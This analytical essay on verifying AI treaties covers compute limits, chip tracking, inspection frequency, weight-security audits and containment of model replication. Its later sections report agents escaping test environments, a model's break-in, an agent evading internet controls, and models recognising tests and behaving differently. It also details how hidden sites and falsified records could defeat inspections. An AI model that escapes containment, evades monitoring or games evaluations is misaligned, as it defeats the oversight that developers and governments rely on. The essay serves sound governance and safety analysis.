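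In the earlier inequality, K rises every year as the economy comes to depend more on AI. If B stays at 100 while K grows from 10 to 60, the probability leaders require before they act rises from 10 to 60 per cent. They would need much better evidence while a shorter H gave them less time to collect it. If they came to believe that a rival's superintelligence would probably be safe, B could fall below K, and even conclusive proof would not persuade them to act.

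Kokotajlo replies that the heavy losses are deliberate. He doesn't want countries destroying each other's computers over a tariff, and he thinks a major power would still accept the losses if it believed it was about to lose all its power. Governments would handle lesser disputes through ordinary diplomacy. In the scenario, for example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns on the job, American regulators consider this dangerous, and the two presidents argue until both agree to ban it.

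Kokotajlo concedes that a threat to destroy the data centres might be a bluff. A new president who favoured AI might point to real progress in safety and go ahead, and other countries might be too unsure of the danger to ruin their economies over it. He considers even this outcome a great improvement on the present course, because people would have had several more years to understand AI and criticise the safety evidence. That may be true, but it doesn't fully answer Davidson, because those years would also have made the final race much faster, leaving less time to discover whether the safety evidence was wrong.

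The AI Futures Project has run about ten role-playing exercises that began with an agreement like Plan A. Kokotajlo says these went much better on average than exercises without one. But in about two of the exercises with an agreement, a new administration dropped the limits and raced to superintelligence, and misaligned AI systems took over. At least one of those agreements left out full transparency, and the players made up the events, so the exercises are weak evidence about what real presidents would do.

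In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, 1a3orn makes the related criticism that Plan A lets two countries cripple each other's economies but gives them no procedure for settling disputes first. 1a3orn adds that a country might use this power for other reasons. For example, China might gain from destroying both countries' data centres if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did. Evidence of an intelligence explosion would also be less clear than a radar detection of missiles, because it would come from experts who are notorious for disagreeing. One of Plan A's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better system of decisions, but still thought transparency and mutual vulnerability were a significant improvement on having neither.

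### Automatic execution

Davidson suggests that, as compute accumulates, countries could get around hesitant leaders by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres whenever they detected a violation, without a person's approval. This would remove the human decision from L and make the threat more believable, much like Kavka's imagined retaliation machine. It would not help if the monitors missed the violation.

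An automatic system would also remove the last check on a false alarm. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided the report was wrong, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently misled the satellites. An automatic system might not have taken the small number of missiles into account.

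The systems would need to be extremely reliable. If the American and Chinese systems each had a 1 per cent chance a month of wrongly detecting a violation, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years would be 91 per cent. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, each system could raise a false alarm only about once in 2,000 years. Engineers could test the systems only against simulated violations, and a real cheat would try something they had not simulated. A terrorist group or a hostile AI system could also fake a violation to make the two countries attack each other's economies. Bombing without human approval would also be hard to reconcile with the understanding on human control of military AI that Bessent reported from Shenzhen.

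At an H of 14 hours, human judgement may be too slow to prevent a real breakout, so Davidson's suggestion can't be dismissed just because it is dangerous. But the risk of error seems too high for any irreversible action. Automating only the chips' stop signal would be safer, provided the chips could restart when the codes resumed. At the false alarm rate assumed above, the two systems would cause an unnecessary stoppage about once every four years. A stoppage of a day or two could be very costly in an economy that ran on AI, but it would leave the data centres intact. If the chips kept running after the codes stopped, leaders would have strong evidence of tampering and could decide whether to bomb with much less doubt.

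### Building less compute

Davidson would prefer that countries stop the accumulation by banning new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement collapsed, a violator would have to build the extra computers before it could use them, so H would be much longer. He also thinks it would be easier to start this way and permit more chips later than to start with Plan A and then persuade countries to destroy valuable factories.

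*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls his criticism constructive, and Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with a version of the plan that restricted data centres instead. He still sees reasons to prefer more hardware. A country can destroy a data centre but can't uninvent an algorithm, and new kinds of AI may undermine existing safety methods. Plentiful compute would also let developers use a safer design, such as one whose reasoning people can read, even if it needed ten times as much compute.

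A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed going further and dismantling the factories that make advanced chips and the machines that equip them. The reader guessed that a country would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train frontier models again. One of the authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about a secret project with 100,000 chips. Under Plan A, legitimate projects would stay well ahead of it. If they had all stopped, the secret project could slowly improve its algorithms until it was the most advanced in the world.

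## Chips, data centres and training runs as earlier points of prohibition

Dismantling the world's chip factories would be an extreme way of stopping dangerous AI at an earlier step. More moderate proposals would let the factories keep running, but would require owners to register every large collection of chips and would limit what anyone may train on them.

### How an earlier prohibition lengthens H

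As with plutonium, forbidding an earlier step lengthens the time from violation to irreversible harm (H) because the violation happens sooner. Suppose a company needs six months to build a secret data centre and four months to train a dangerous model in it, and can then copy the model to other sites immediately. Other governments need 45 days to respond once they know of the violation.

| What the law forbids | H | Response window |
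|---|---|---|
| Having the finished model | 0 days | −45 days |
| Training the model | 120 days | 75 days |
| Building an unregistered data centre | 300 days | 255 days |

Prohibiting an earlier step adds time only if the company still has to take that step after the rule comes into force. If it finished the building a year before the rule, H is 120 days again. An agreement on AI chips therefore has to deal with the millions of chips that already exist.

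An earlier step is also further from the harm, and most people who take it have no bad intentions. A precursor is a good one to prohibit if the harm requires it, it takes a long time, outsiders can see it, and it has few innocent uses, so that the rule doesn't forbid much harmless work. Separated plutonium meets these criteria fairly well, because few people other than bomb-makers have much use for it. AI chips do much worse on the last criterion because they have many innocent uses.

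### Chips, buildings and training runs compared

| Step | Does the harm require it? | Time needed | Visible from outside? | Innocent uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making chips | Only if the violator has no stock | Years for a new factory, months for a batch from an existing one | Yes, because few companies can do it | Very many |
| Building a data centre | Usually, but existing buildings may do | About four months to several years | Yes if large | Very many |
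| A large training run | Yes for a new frontier model | Weeks to months | Hardly | Most runs today |

Chip production is the slowest step for a country that has to start from nothing. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, had decades of experience and willing suppliers when it began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021, and it still did not reach volume production there until the end of 2024. A country without that experience or those suppliers would take longer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the world scrapped its AI chips and their supply chain, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. But a violator that already has a large stock of chips can skip this step.

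Data centres can be built faster. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI said it had installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days. Securing electricity often takes longer than constructing the building. Epoch AI found that a developer who wants new power stations has to plan three to five years ahead. That delay helps inspectors only with the largest projects, since a site with a few hundred chips can use an ordinary commercial connection.

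Of these steps, a training run is the closest to the harm, and nobody can create a new frontier model without one. But it leaves inspectors the least time and is hard to distinguish from permitted work. Most proposals therefore combine controls on several steps. Governments would count the chips, which are easier to track, and then check how their owners use them.

### A ban above 10^24 FLOP

Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes superintelligence would probably kill everyone if companies built it with anything like present methods. They drafted a treaty that would set low limits on training to prevent the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and a technical body would run the inspections.

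| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

Developers of monitored runs would have to hand over their code, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and use only techniques on an approved list. An unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had done forbidden research, because the treaty also restricts work on better training methods and chips.

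Any collection of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site within 120 days of the treaty's start. Owners could keep large data centres where they are and let inspectors in. They might have to move smaller collections to a shared site and use them remotely. Governments would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

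The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume low-precision arithmetic and 50 per cent efficiency, which gives each H100 about 10^15 operations a second, two and a half times the rate assumed earlier for the month-long run on ten thousand chips. At the higher rate, 16 undeclared H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. The limit on further training is easier to break, because the same chips would pass 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks and their owner could start from any powerful model whose weights are public.

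The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would have to prove only that the run took place, not what it was intended to do. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan likewise treated a national enrichment plant as a breach in itself.

The procedure for suspicious sites is weaker. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to inspect, up to 20 times a year. But every member of the executive council would have to agree to the inspection, and the council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries would keep spying on each other, but the other might have to decide how to respond without seeing inside the site.

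### What inspectors would check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and several sites can train one model together. Inspectors could start with simple methods, such as counting the chips at each declared site and installing cameras to check that none leave.

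Later, chips might report their location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in its replies would limit how far it could be from each server. It would sign each reply with a secret key stored inside it. If the owner extracted the key, another device could send the replies from the declared site while the chip worked somewhere else.

Checking what the chips do is harder. In compute accounting, the operator keeps a record of every job, and inspectors rerun a sample to see whether they get the same results. They would rerun the jobs in a data centre that both countries trust not to leak the code. If the confirmed jobs account for nearly all the available chip time, too little is left for a forbidden run.

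The accounts would have to be very accurate to enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP. At MIRI's assumed rate, a run of that size takes about 280,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, so the run would use only 1.3 per cent of them. Idle periods and failed jobs could easily hide that much.

Another method is to make the forbidden run impractical. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart give the example of dividing a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The groups could still serve customers but couldn't efficiently work together on one large training run. This would work well against a run that needs thousands of chips. But a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 90 days, so enforcing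 MIRI's limit would require smaller groups or additional checks.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recommend six largely independent layers of verification, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to defeat the others. One layer uses security features inside the chips, another taps the connections between chips, and a third measures physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

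Governments could set up the layers that rely on people fairly quickly, though nobody knows how well they would work. A whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect cheats could get around the technical layers until engineers solve a list of open problems. Their study also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would reach about 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit, so even a complete set of these tools might not be enough to enforce that limit.

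Estimates of when the technology could be ready vary. Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they survey need years of research, although engineers might design and test one secure device for existing chips in under two years. Astral Codex Ten reports that the equipment for Plan A would take one to two years. Until then, inspectors could switch off any chips they can't check and make sure they stay off. This is reliable but would also stop the owners from using those chips for anything harmless.

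### A four-month run in a declared data centre

How often inspectors need to check depends on how fast governments can respond. Suppose an operator hides a 120-day training run among the permitted jobs at a declared site, and the harm becomes irreversible when the run ends. Assume also that an inspection always reveals a run in progress, and that the run is equally likely to start at any point between inspections. The table gives the chance that governments can stop the run before it ends.

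| Response time | Last useful day for detection | Inspection every 7 days | Every 30 days | Every 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Day 106 | 100% | 100% | 29% |
| 45 days | Day 75 | 100% | 100% | 21% |
| 100 days | Day 20 | 100% | 67% | 5% |

Two weeks might be enough time to act if the treaty already allowed inspectors to cut the power. A hundred days is closer to the 82 that the Security Council took to agree on sanctions after North Korea's test of September 2016. An operator who knew the inspection dates would start a training run just after a visit. Yearly inspection would then fail in either case, and monthly inspection would fail if governments needed 100 days.

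Real inspectors would miss some runs. If each visit had only a 30 per cent chance of revealing the run and governments needed 45 days to respond, weekly inspectors would have ten visits early enough to allow a response, and a 97 per cent chance of finding the run in time. Monthly inspectors would have two such visits and a 51 per cent chance. These figures assume that the visits are independent. If the operator had found a way to fake the records, every visit might fail for the same reason.

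Using more chips shortens a training run. Ten thousand H100s need about four months to reach 10^26 FLOP, but 100,000 need only 12 days. An operator with that many chips could finish between monthly inspections, and governments that needed two weeks to respond would be too late however often inspectors visited. This is a good reason for MIRI's draft to require continuous monitoring at declared sites.

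Even a timely response might not recover everything. A half-finished training run may have produced a working model that is only somewhat worse than the planned one, whereas half of a model's weights would be of little use to a thief. If the half-trained model is already dangerous, H ends well before day 120. The operator can also save copies during the run and resume from the last one elsewhere, so inspectors would have to secure those copies as well as stop the machines.

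### Data centres that nobody has declared

Frequent inspections help only at sites that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into preventing misuse of registered chips, keeping new chips inside the system, and finding existing chips that are hidden. They conclude that finding hidden chips is the first of these tasks to become impractical as violations need less compute.

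Registered chips remain manageable because inspectors can shut them down as a last resort. New chips are also fairly easy to control, since only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. But inspectors can find a hidden site only if some sign distinguishes it from millions of other buildings.

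The main sign visible to satellites is the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with a tenth as many chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. The table lists these findings alongside what each site could train in four months at MIRI's assumed rate.

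| H100s | Power | Training compute in four months | Chance of discovery by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 10^24 FLOP | Almost none |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 10^25 FLOP | Low |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 10^26 FLOP | Good, unless the owner hides the site |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 10^27 FLOP | High, though concealment may be possible |

The smallest of these sites could reach MIRI's limit in about four months without satellites detecting it. That may not be disastrous in itself, because MIRI set the limit below the level at which it expected models to become dangerous with the methods of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about twenty times as much compute as the limit allows. But inspectors can't rely on satellites to enforce the limit as written. Scher and colleagues also expect sites with fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, and are unsure about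 those with 1,000.

Electricity records have similar limits. A constant load of 10 megawatts stands out, but it could also come from a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a large hospital. A load of 0.1 megawatts could come from any of millions of American businesses. The owner might also generate power on site. Inspectors would need the local utility's help to see the records.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above that size and missed all four of the smaller ones in the sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, particularly if they combine images with informers and sales records. But the test did not involve owners who were trying to hide their data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding the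 largest would be difficult.

Better training methods make this problem worse every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If training a dangerous model now takes 10,000 H100s for four months, the same run would take about 1,100 after two years and about 120 after four years. The site needed would shrink from one that satellites can usually find to one little bigger than a shipping container. MIRI's restrictions on research are meant to slow this decline, but researchers can test many ideas on few chips, so their work is harder to observe than a data centre.

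### Whether 98.5 per cent is enough

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic about locating chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, it estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most are in huge data centres, and the two governments would trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about Plan A, similarly say that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare.

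Public records don't yet support a figure that high. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them, but the sites they had identified held only 15 per cent of the chips. Governments could find many more by requiring declarations and searching company records. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips, or 5 per cent, would remain unaccounted for.

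Smuggling is another reason for doubt, because a smuggled chip's sales record gives the wrong location. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing capacity equal to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI compute. Many of these chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, where the Chinese government could find them if it wanted to. American inspectors would have to trust that it had looked, or find the chips without reliable records.

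Even if the estimate is right, 1.5 per cent of 20.2 million chips is still about 300,000. If they were all H100s and could work together, they could perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP in four months, about 3,000 times MIRI's limit. A single site of that size would be very hard to hide. Smaller sites could train a model together over the internet, though less efficiently, and researchers are improving the methods.

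The same hidden chips matter less under Plan A than under MIRI's treaty, because the treaty would stop the legitimate projects that could stay ahead of a secret one. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. This seems right for a complete halt, and it makes the 98.5 per cent figure much less reassuring.

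Time could also help the inspectors. If they track every new chip from the factory, a secret project can't add to its hidden stock, which will shrink as chips fail. Whether the project gets weaker depends on how fast its researchers improve their methods. If half the chips failed over four years while the compute needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, the project could do about 40 times as much with the remaining chips as it could with the full stock at the start.

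### Harmless work and changing limits

The most obvious objection to these rules is that they forbid or burden much harmless work. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and none had caused a catastrophe. A company that wanted to train a better translator or tutor might exceed MIRI's limit without coming close to superintelligence. The restrictions on research would also affect people who never use many chips.

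Registration accounts for little of this burden. A company that declares its chips can still use them to run existing models, and Rodriguez and Cox report that monitoring equipment might add only 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre. Most of the burden comes from the ban on training, which prevents harmless work. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute instead.

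They also allow for exceptions and revisions. The technical body could authorise larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, and could propose new limits as the evidence changed. Some such procedure is necessary because a fixed limit becomes outdated. As chips get cheaper, more ordinary products exceed it. Epoch AI projected that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030. Better methods also allow dangerous models to stay below the limit.

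Limits may be harder to revise in practice than on paper. The head of the technical body could change a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. Each country would know which of its own companies would gain or lose from the change. If one country had found a way to train powerful models just below the limit, it would have a reason to veto a lower one, and the other country might not know why.

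A higher compute limit would allow more harmless work and make breaches easier to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals whose bans start at 10^24, 10^25 and, in two cases, 10^27 FLOP. To break a ban at 10^27 within four months, a violator would need about 100,000 H100s and a site that satellites would probably find. But anyone could then lawfully train a model with 10^26 FLOP, even if that proved to be enough for a dangerous one.

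## Earlier points of prohibition for theft and replication

A limit on training compute does not stop an existing dangerous model from being stolen or copying itself, because neither requires a new data centre. To give inspectors more time before theft or replication happens, a prohibition has to cover what developers do with a model once they have it.

Before theft or replication, a developer has often taken one of two risky steps, either holding the model without adequate security or running it with access to outside systems before testing what it does there. The Hugging Face attack started with the second step, since the agents could reach the internet from the computers on which OpenAI was still testing them. Neither step harms anyone by itself, and either can go on for months before something goes wrong.

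### Detecting a weakness instead of a theft

To detect a theft, a security team must notice one transfer among many, possibly in logs that the thief has altered. Weak security is easier to find because it stays weak until somebody fixes it. An inspector can check how many employees can read a model's weights, whether the files are encrypted, and whether the limits on outgoing data work. The inspector also knows which company is responsible, and that company can still correct the problem.

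Similarly, it is easier to establish whether a training cluster has an internet connection than whether a model would misuse one. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a discussion among 76 experts in London in December 2025. Some of them suggested a red line of this kind, under which developers would deny advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on and keep them away from large financial and cloud computing services. Participants also said that a capable model might find a way round the restrictions or persuade a person to obtain the resources for it.

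Under a duty to keep the weights secure, the time to irreversible harm (H) runs from when security lapses to when someone exploits the lapse. Nobody knows in advance when that will happen, so inspectors can only reduce the chance that it happens before the lapse is fixed.

Suppose a laboratory with a serious weakness has a 20 per cent chance of having its weights stolen within a year, and the risk is constant over time. The chance of a theft within t years is then 1 − 0.8^t. Auditors visit every three months and always find the weakness, which is equally likely to appear at any time between visits. The laboratory then takes a month to repair it. On average the weakness lasts two and a half months, and the chance of a theft during that time is 4.5 per cent.

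| Time between audits | Chance of theft if repair takes a month | Chance of theft if the laboratory disconnects the weights at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12% | 10% |
| 3 months | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| 1 month | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 1 week | 2.1% | 0.2% |

Quarterly audits protect the weights as well as monthly audits do if the quarterly auditors can have the weights disconnected immediately and the monthly auditors have to wait a month for repairs. A treaty or law should therefore specify what happens when an auditor finds a weakness.

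Even with quarterly audits, if ten laboratories each had one such weakness a year and took a month to repair it, the chance that at least one of them had its weights stolen would be 37 per cent. The 20 per cent is only an assumption, and it could be far too low for a laboratory that a leading state has decided to steal from. RAND judged in 2024 that no internet-connected model could be adequately secure against such states. An auditor who applied that standard would find a weakness that nobody could repair in a month, so the laboratory could comply only by keeping the model offline or not having it.

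### Security and testing duties so far

Many leading developers have promised to add safeguards, such as better security for the weights, when their models reach certain capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve policies of this kind, the first from September 2023. A company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did when it gave autonomous replication less weight. California's SB 53 makes such promises firmer by requiring the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

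OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to the company's released models, but to its internal models only when they might evade human oversight. The Hugging Face attack made clear that internal models matter at least as much as released ones.

The EU's AI Act already includes a duty to protect models against theft. Companies that sign the code of practice also agree to name the kinds of attackers they intend to stop, including dishonest insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. In Illinois, SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028.

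Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company for an extended period. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI so that safety work could keep up. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving such evaluators access similar to an employee's. They would check whether it followed its stated practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would adopt the approach too (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

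Anthropic has done more to keep its promise. By 15 October, six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction. Another evaluator, SecureBio, has a narrower task and needs approval to publish.

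OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November. One of them, Transluce, describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It gets six weeks of access from early December, which it says is not comparable to an employee's access. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A critic in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but concluded that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

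OpenAI has also called for safety cases in frontier training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September apply the idea before deployment, to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. A developer would have to show that it trains the model to behave as intended, contains it and monitors it. The guidelines also recommend records that nobody can alter and a system that automatically pauses a run when it detects dangerous behaviour. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" (*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, The Indian Express), so it did not claim to have reached the standard.

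By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also commits the company to training frontier models without live internet access. Transluce's terms allow it to read safety case documentation, but it has only just started work.

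| Measure | Binding? | Carried out by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds in company policies | Partly, where SB 53 applies | Yes, but companies choose most of the thresholds |
| Security duties in the EU | The AI Act is; signing the code is voluntary | In force, with little public evidence of how well companies comply |
| Audits under Illinois SB 315 | From 2028 | No |
| Embedded evaluators | No | METR has started at Anthropic; OpenAI has begun more limited pilots |
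| Safety cases for training | No | OpenAI says it uses them |

Both companies say they want binding rules. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements based on capabilities. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei has called for compulsory testing by outsiders and for an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. Until such a law exists, an evaluator who finds a serious weakness at an American laboratory can usually publish a warning but can't order anyone to act on it.

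### Weaknesses of tests and audits

A testing duty works only if the tests reveal the danger. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to get results that are informative outside the specific settings tested. A model may fail a replication test because the testers gave it poor tools, then succeed with better ones. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, expects tests to become less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of agents.

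A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. This is worse than an ordinary error for a ban on replication, because the models most likely to escape might also be the best at hiding it. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and blocking further progress when the rate reaches a set level. This may help, but it depends on being able to tell when a model has recognised a test.

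*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* would require proof of safety even from developers who can't yet provide it. Nuclear plant operators have to show that failure is extremely unlikely before they start, even if they don't yet know how to build a plant that reliable. By the same reasoning, AI developers who can't make a convincing safety case should design a different kind of system. This requirement would protect people from tests that wrongly clear a model, but only if regulators refused weak evidence. Applied strictly, it would also stop work on most frontier language models, a step governments have shown little willingness to take.

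Audits also miss what happens before and after them. In March 2026, METR published the results of an audit in which one of its employees spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. The audit revealed several new weaknesses. The earliest known break-in by an Anthropic model came only a month later.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that examining a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators embedded in the company can watch training and notice when a safeguard lapses. But most of OpenAI's current arrangements last only weeks or months, and OpenAI and Anthropic both choose their own evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out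 that one of Anthropic's evaluators, Accenture, also runs a joint business group with the company. This gives Accenture a reason not to offend Anthropic.

International enforcement is even harder, because no state has accepted foreign inspection of its AI laboratories. The experts in London expected governments to claim exemptions on national security grounds. Inspectors might also learn how to steal the weights, as they might when checking training limits.

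A security duty may require less foreign inspection than a training limit. A government gains nothing when thieves steal its laboratories' weights, so its own regulator has good reason to enforce the duty. But testing delays new models, and a country that skips it may get ahead, so a foreign government would have to trust that country's regulator or ask for evidence it could check from outside. The Future Society describes one possible form of evidence: before deploying a model, developers would make tamper-proof records of their claims about it. These records would expose a developer that later changed its claims, but not one that had lied from the beginning.

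### Margins below the danger level

Safeguards can allow for inaccurate tests if they apply well before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose a model could sustain a population of copies once it passed 80 per cent of a set of replication tests. The tests may understate its ability by 15 percentage points, and models improve by 5 points a month. A developer that tests every two months would then have to add safeguards at

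80 − 15 − (2 × 5) = 55 per cent.

If the safeguards take three months to install, the threshold falls to 40 per cent. Better protection for buildings and hardware might take two years. At the same rate, models would improve by 120 points in that time, so no threshold could be low enough. Work on those protections therefore has to start regardless of the test results.

A margin also requires a scale that everyone uses in the same way. OpenAI has proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed capability limits. It would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the company's published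 figures. A limit based on perplexity alone would need a very wide margin, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

### Slowing the theft or the spread

Some measures, such as a limit on outgoing data, lengthen H directly, so they help even if the inspector misses the earlier weakness. But a data limit can't make up for slow audits. In the quarterly example, a weakness can last up to four months. To make copying a two-terabyte model take longer than that, the laboratory would have to limit all outgoing traffic to about 1.5 megabits a second. A service producing a million tokens of text a second needs more than twenty times that.

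The limit becomes more practical if a program adds up the outgoing data every day and staff can cut the connection within another day. A limit of about 23 megabits a second would then be low enough even if the thief first compressed the model to a quarter of its size. The same text service needs slightly more than that, so the laboratory would have to check more often or send less.

Faster monitoring is easier when the model itself carries out the theft, because the developer can watch everything the model does. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If staff can't rule out a serious security violation within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it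 covers. If a model began sending out its own two-terabyte file at one gigabit a second and the monitors noticed immediately, less than a quarter of the file would have been sent when staff stopped it an hour later.

Keeping training computers off the internet adds another delay, because a model has to break out before it can copy itself. OpenAI now has its strongest models try to escape so that it can find the gaps first. Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that in September an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The agent did not copy itself, but it reached the internet despite the controls OpenAI had added after July.

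Once copies have escaped, cloud providers and banks could still slow the growth in their number by checking the identity of anyone who rents or pays for a large number of AI chips. Suppose such checks made the population double every two weeks instead of every week. In the earlier example, where responders could remove 50 copies a day, H would rise from about 62 days to 139 and the response window from 41 days to 118.

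Limits on outgoing data can't protect a model whose developer publishes the weights, so a government that wants to keep such a model from people who would misuse it has to require the tests before publication.
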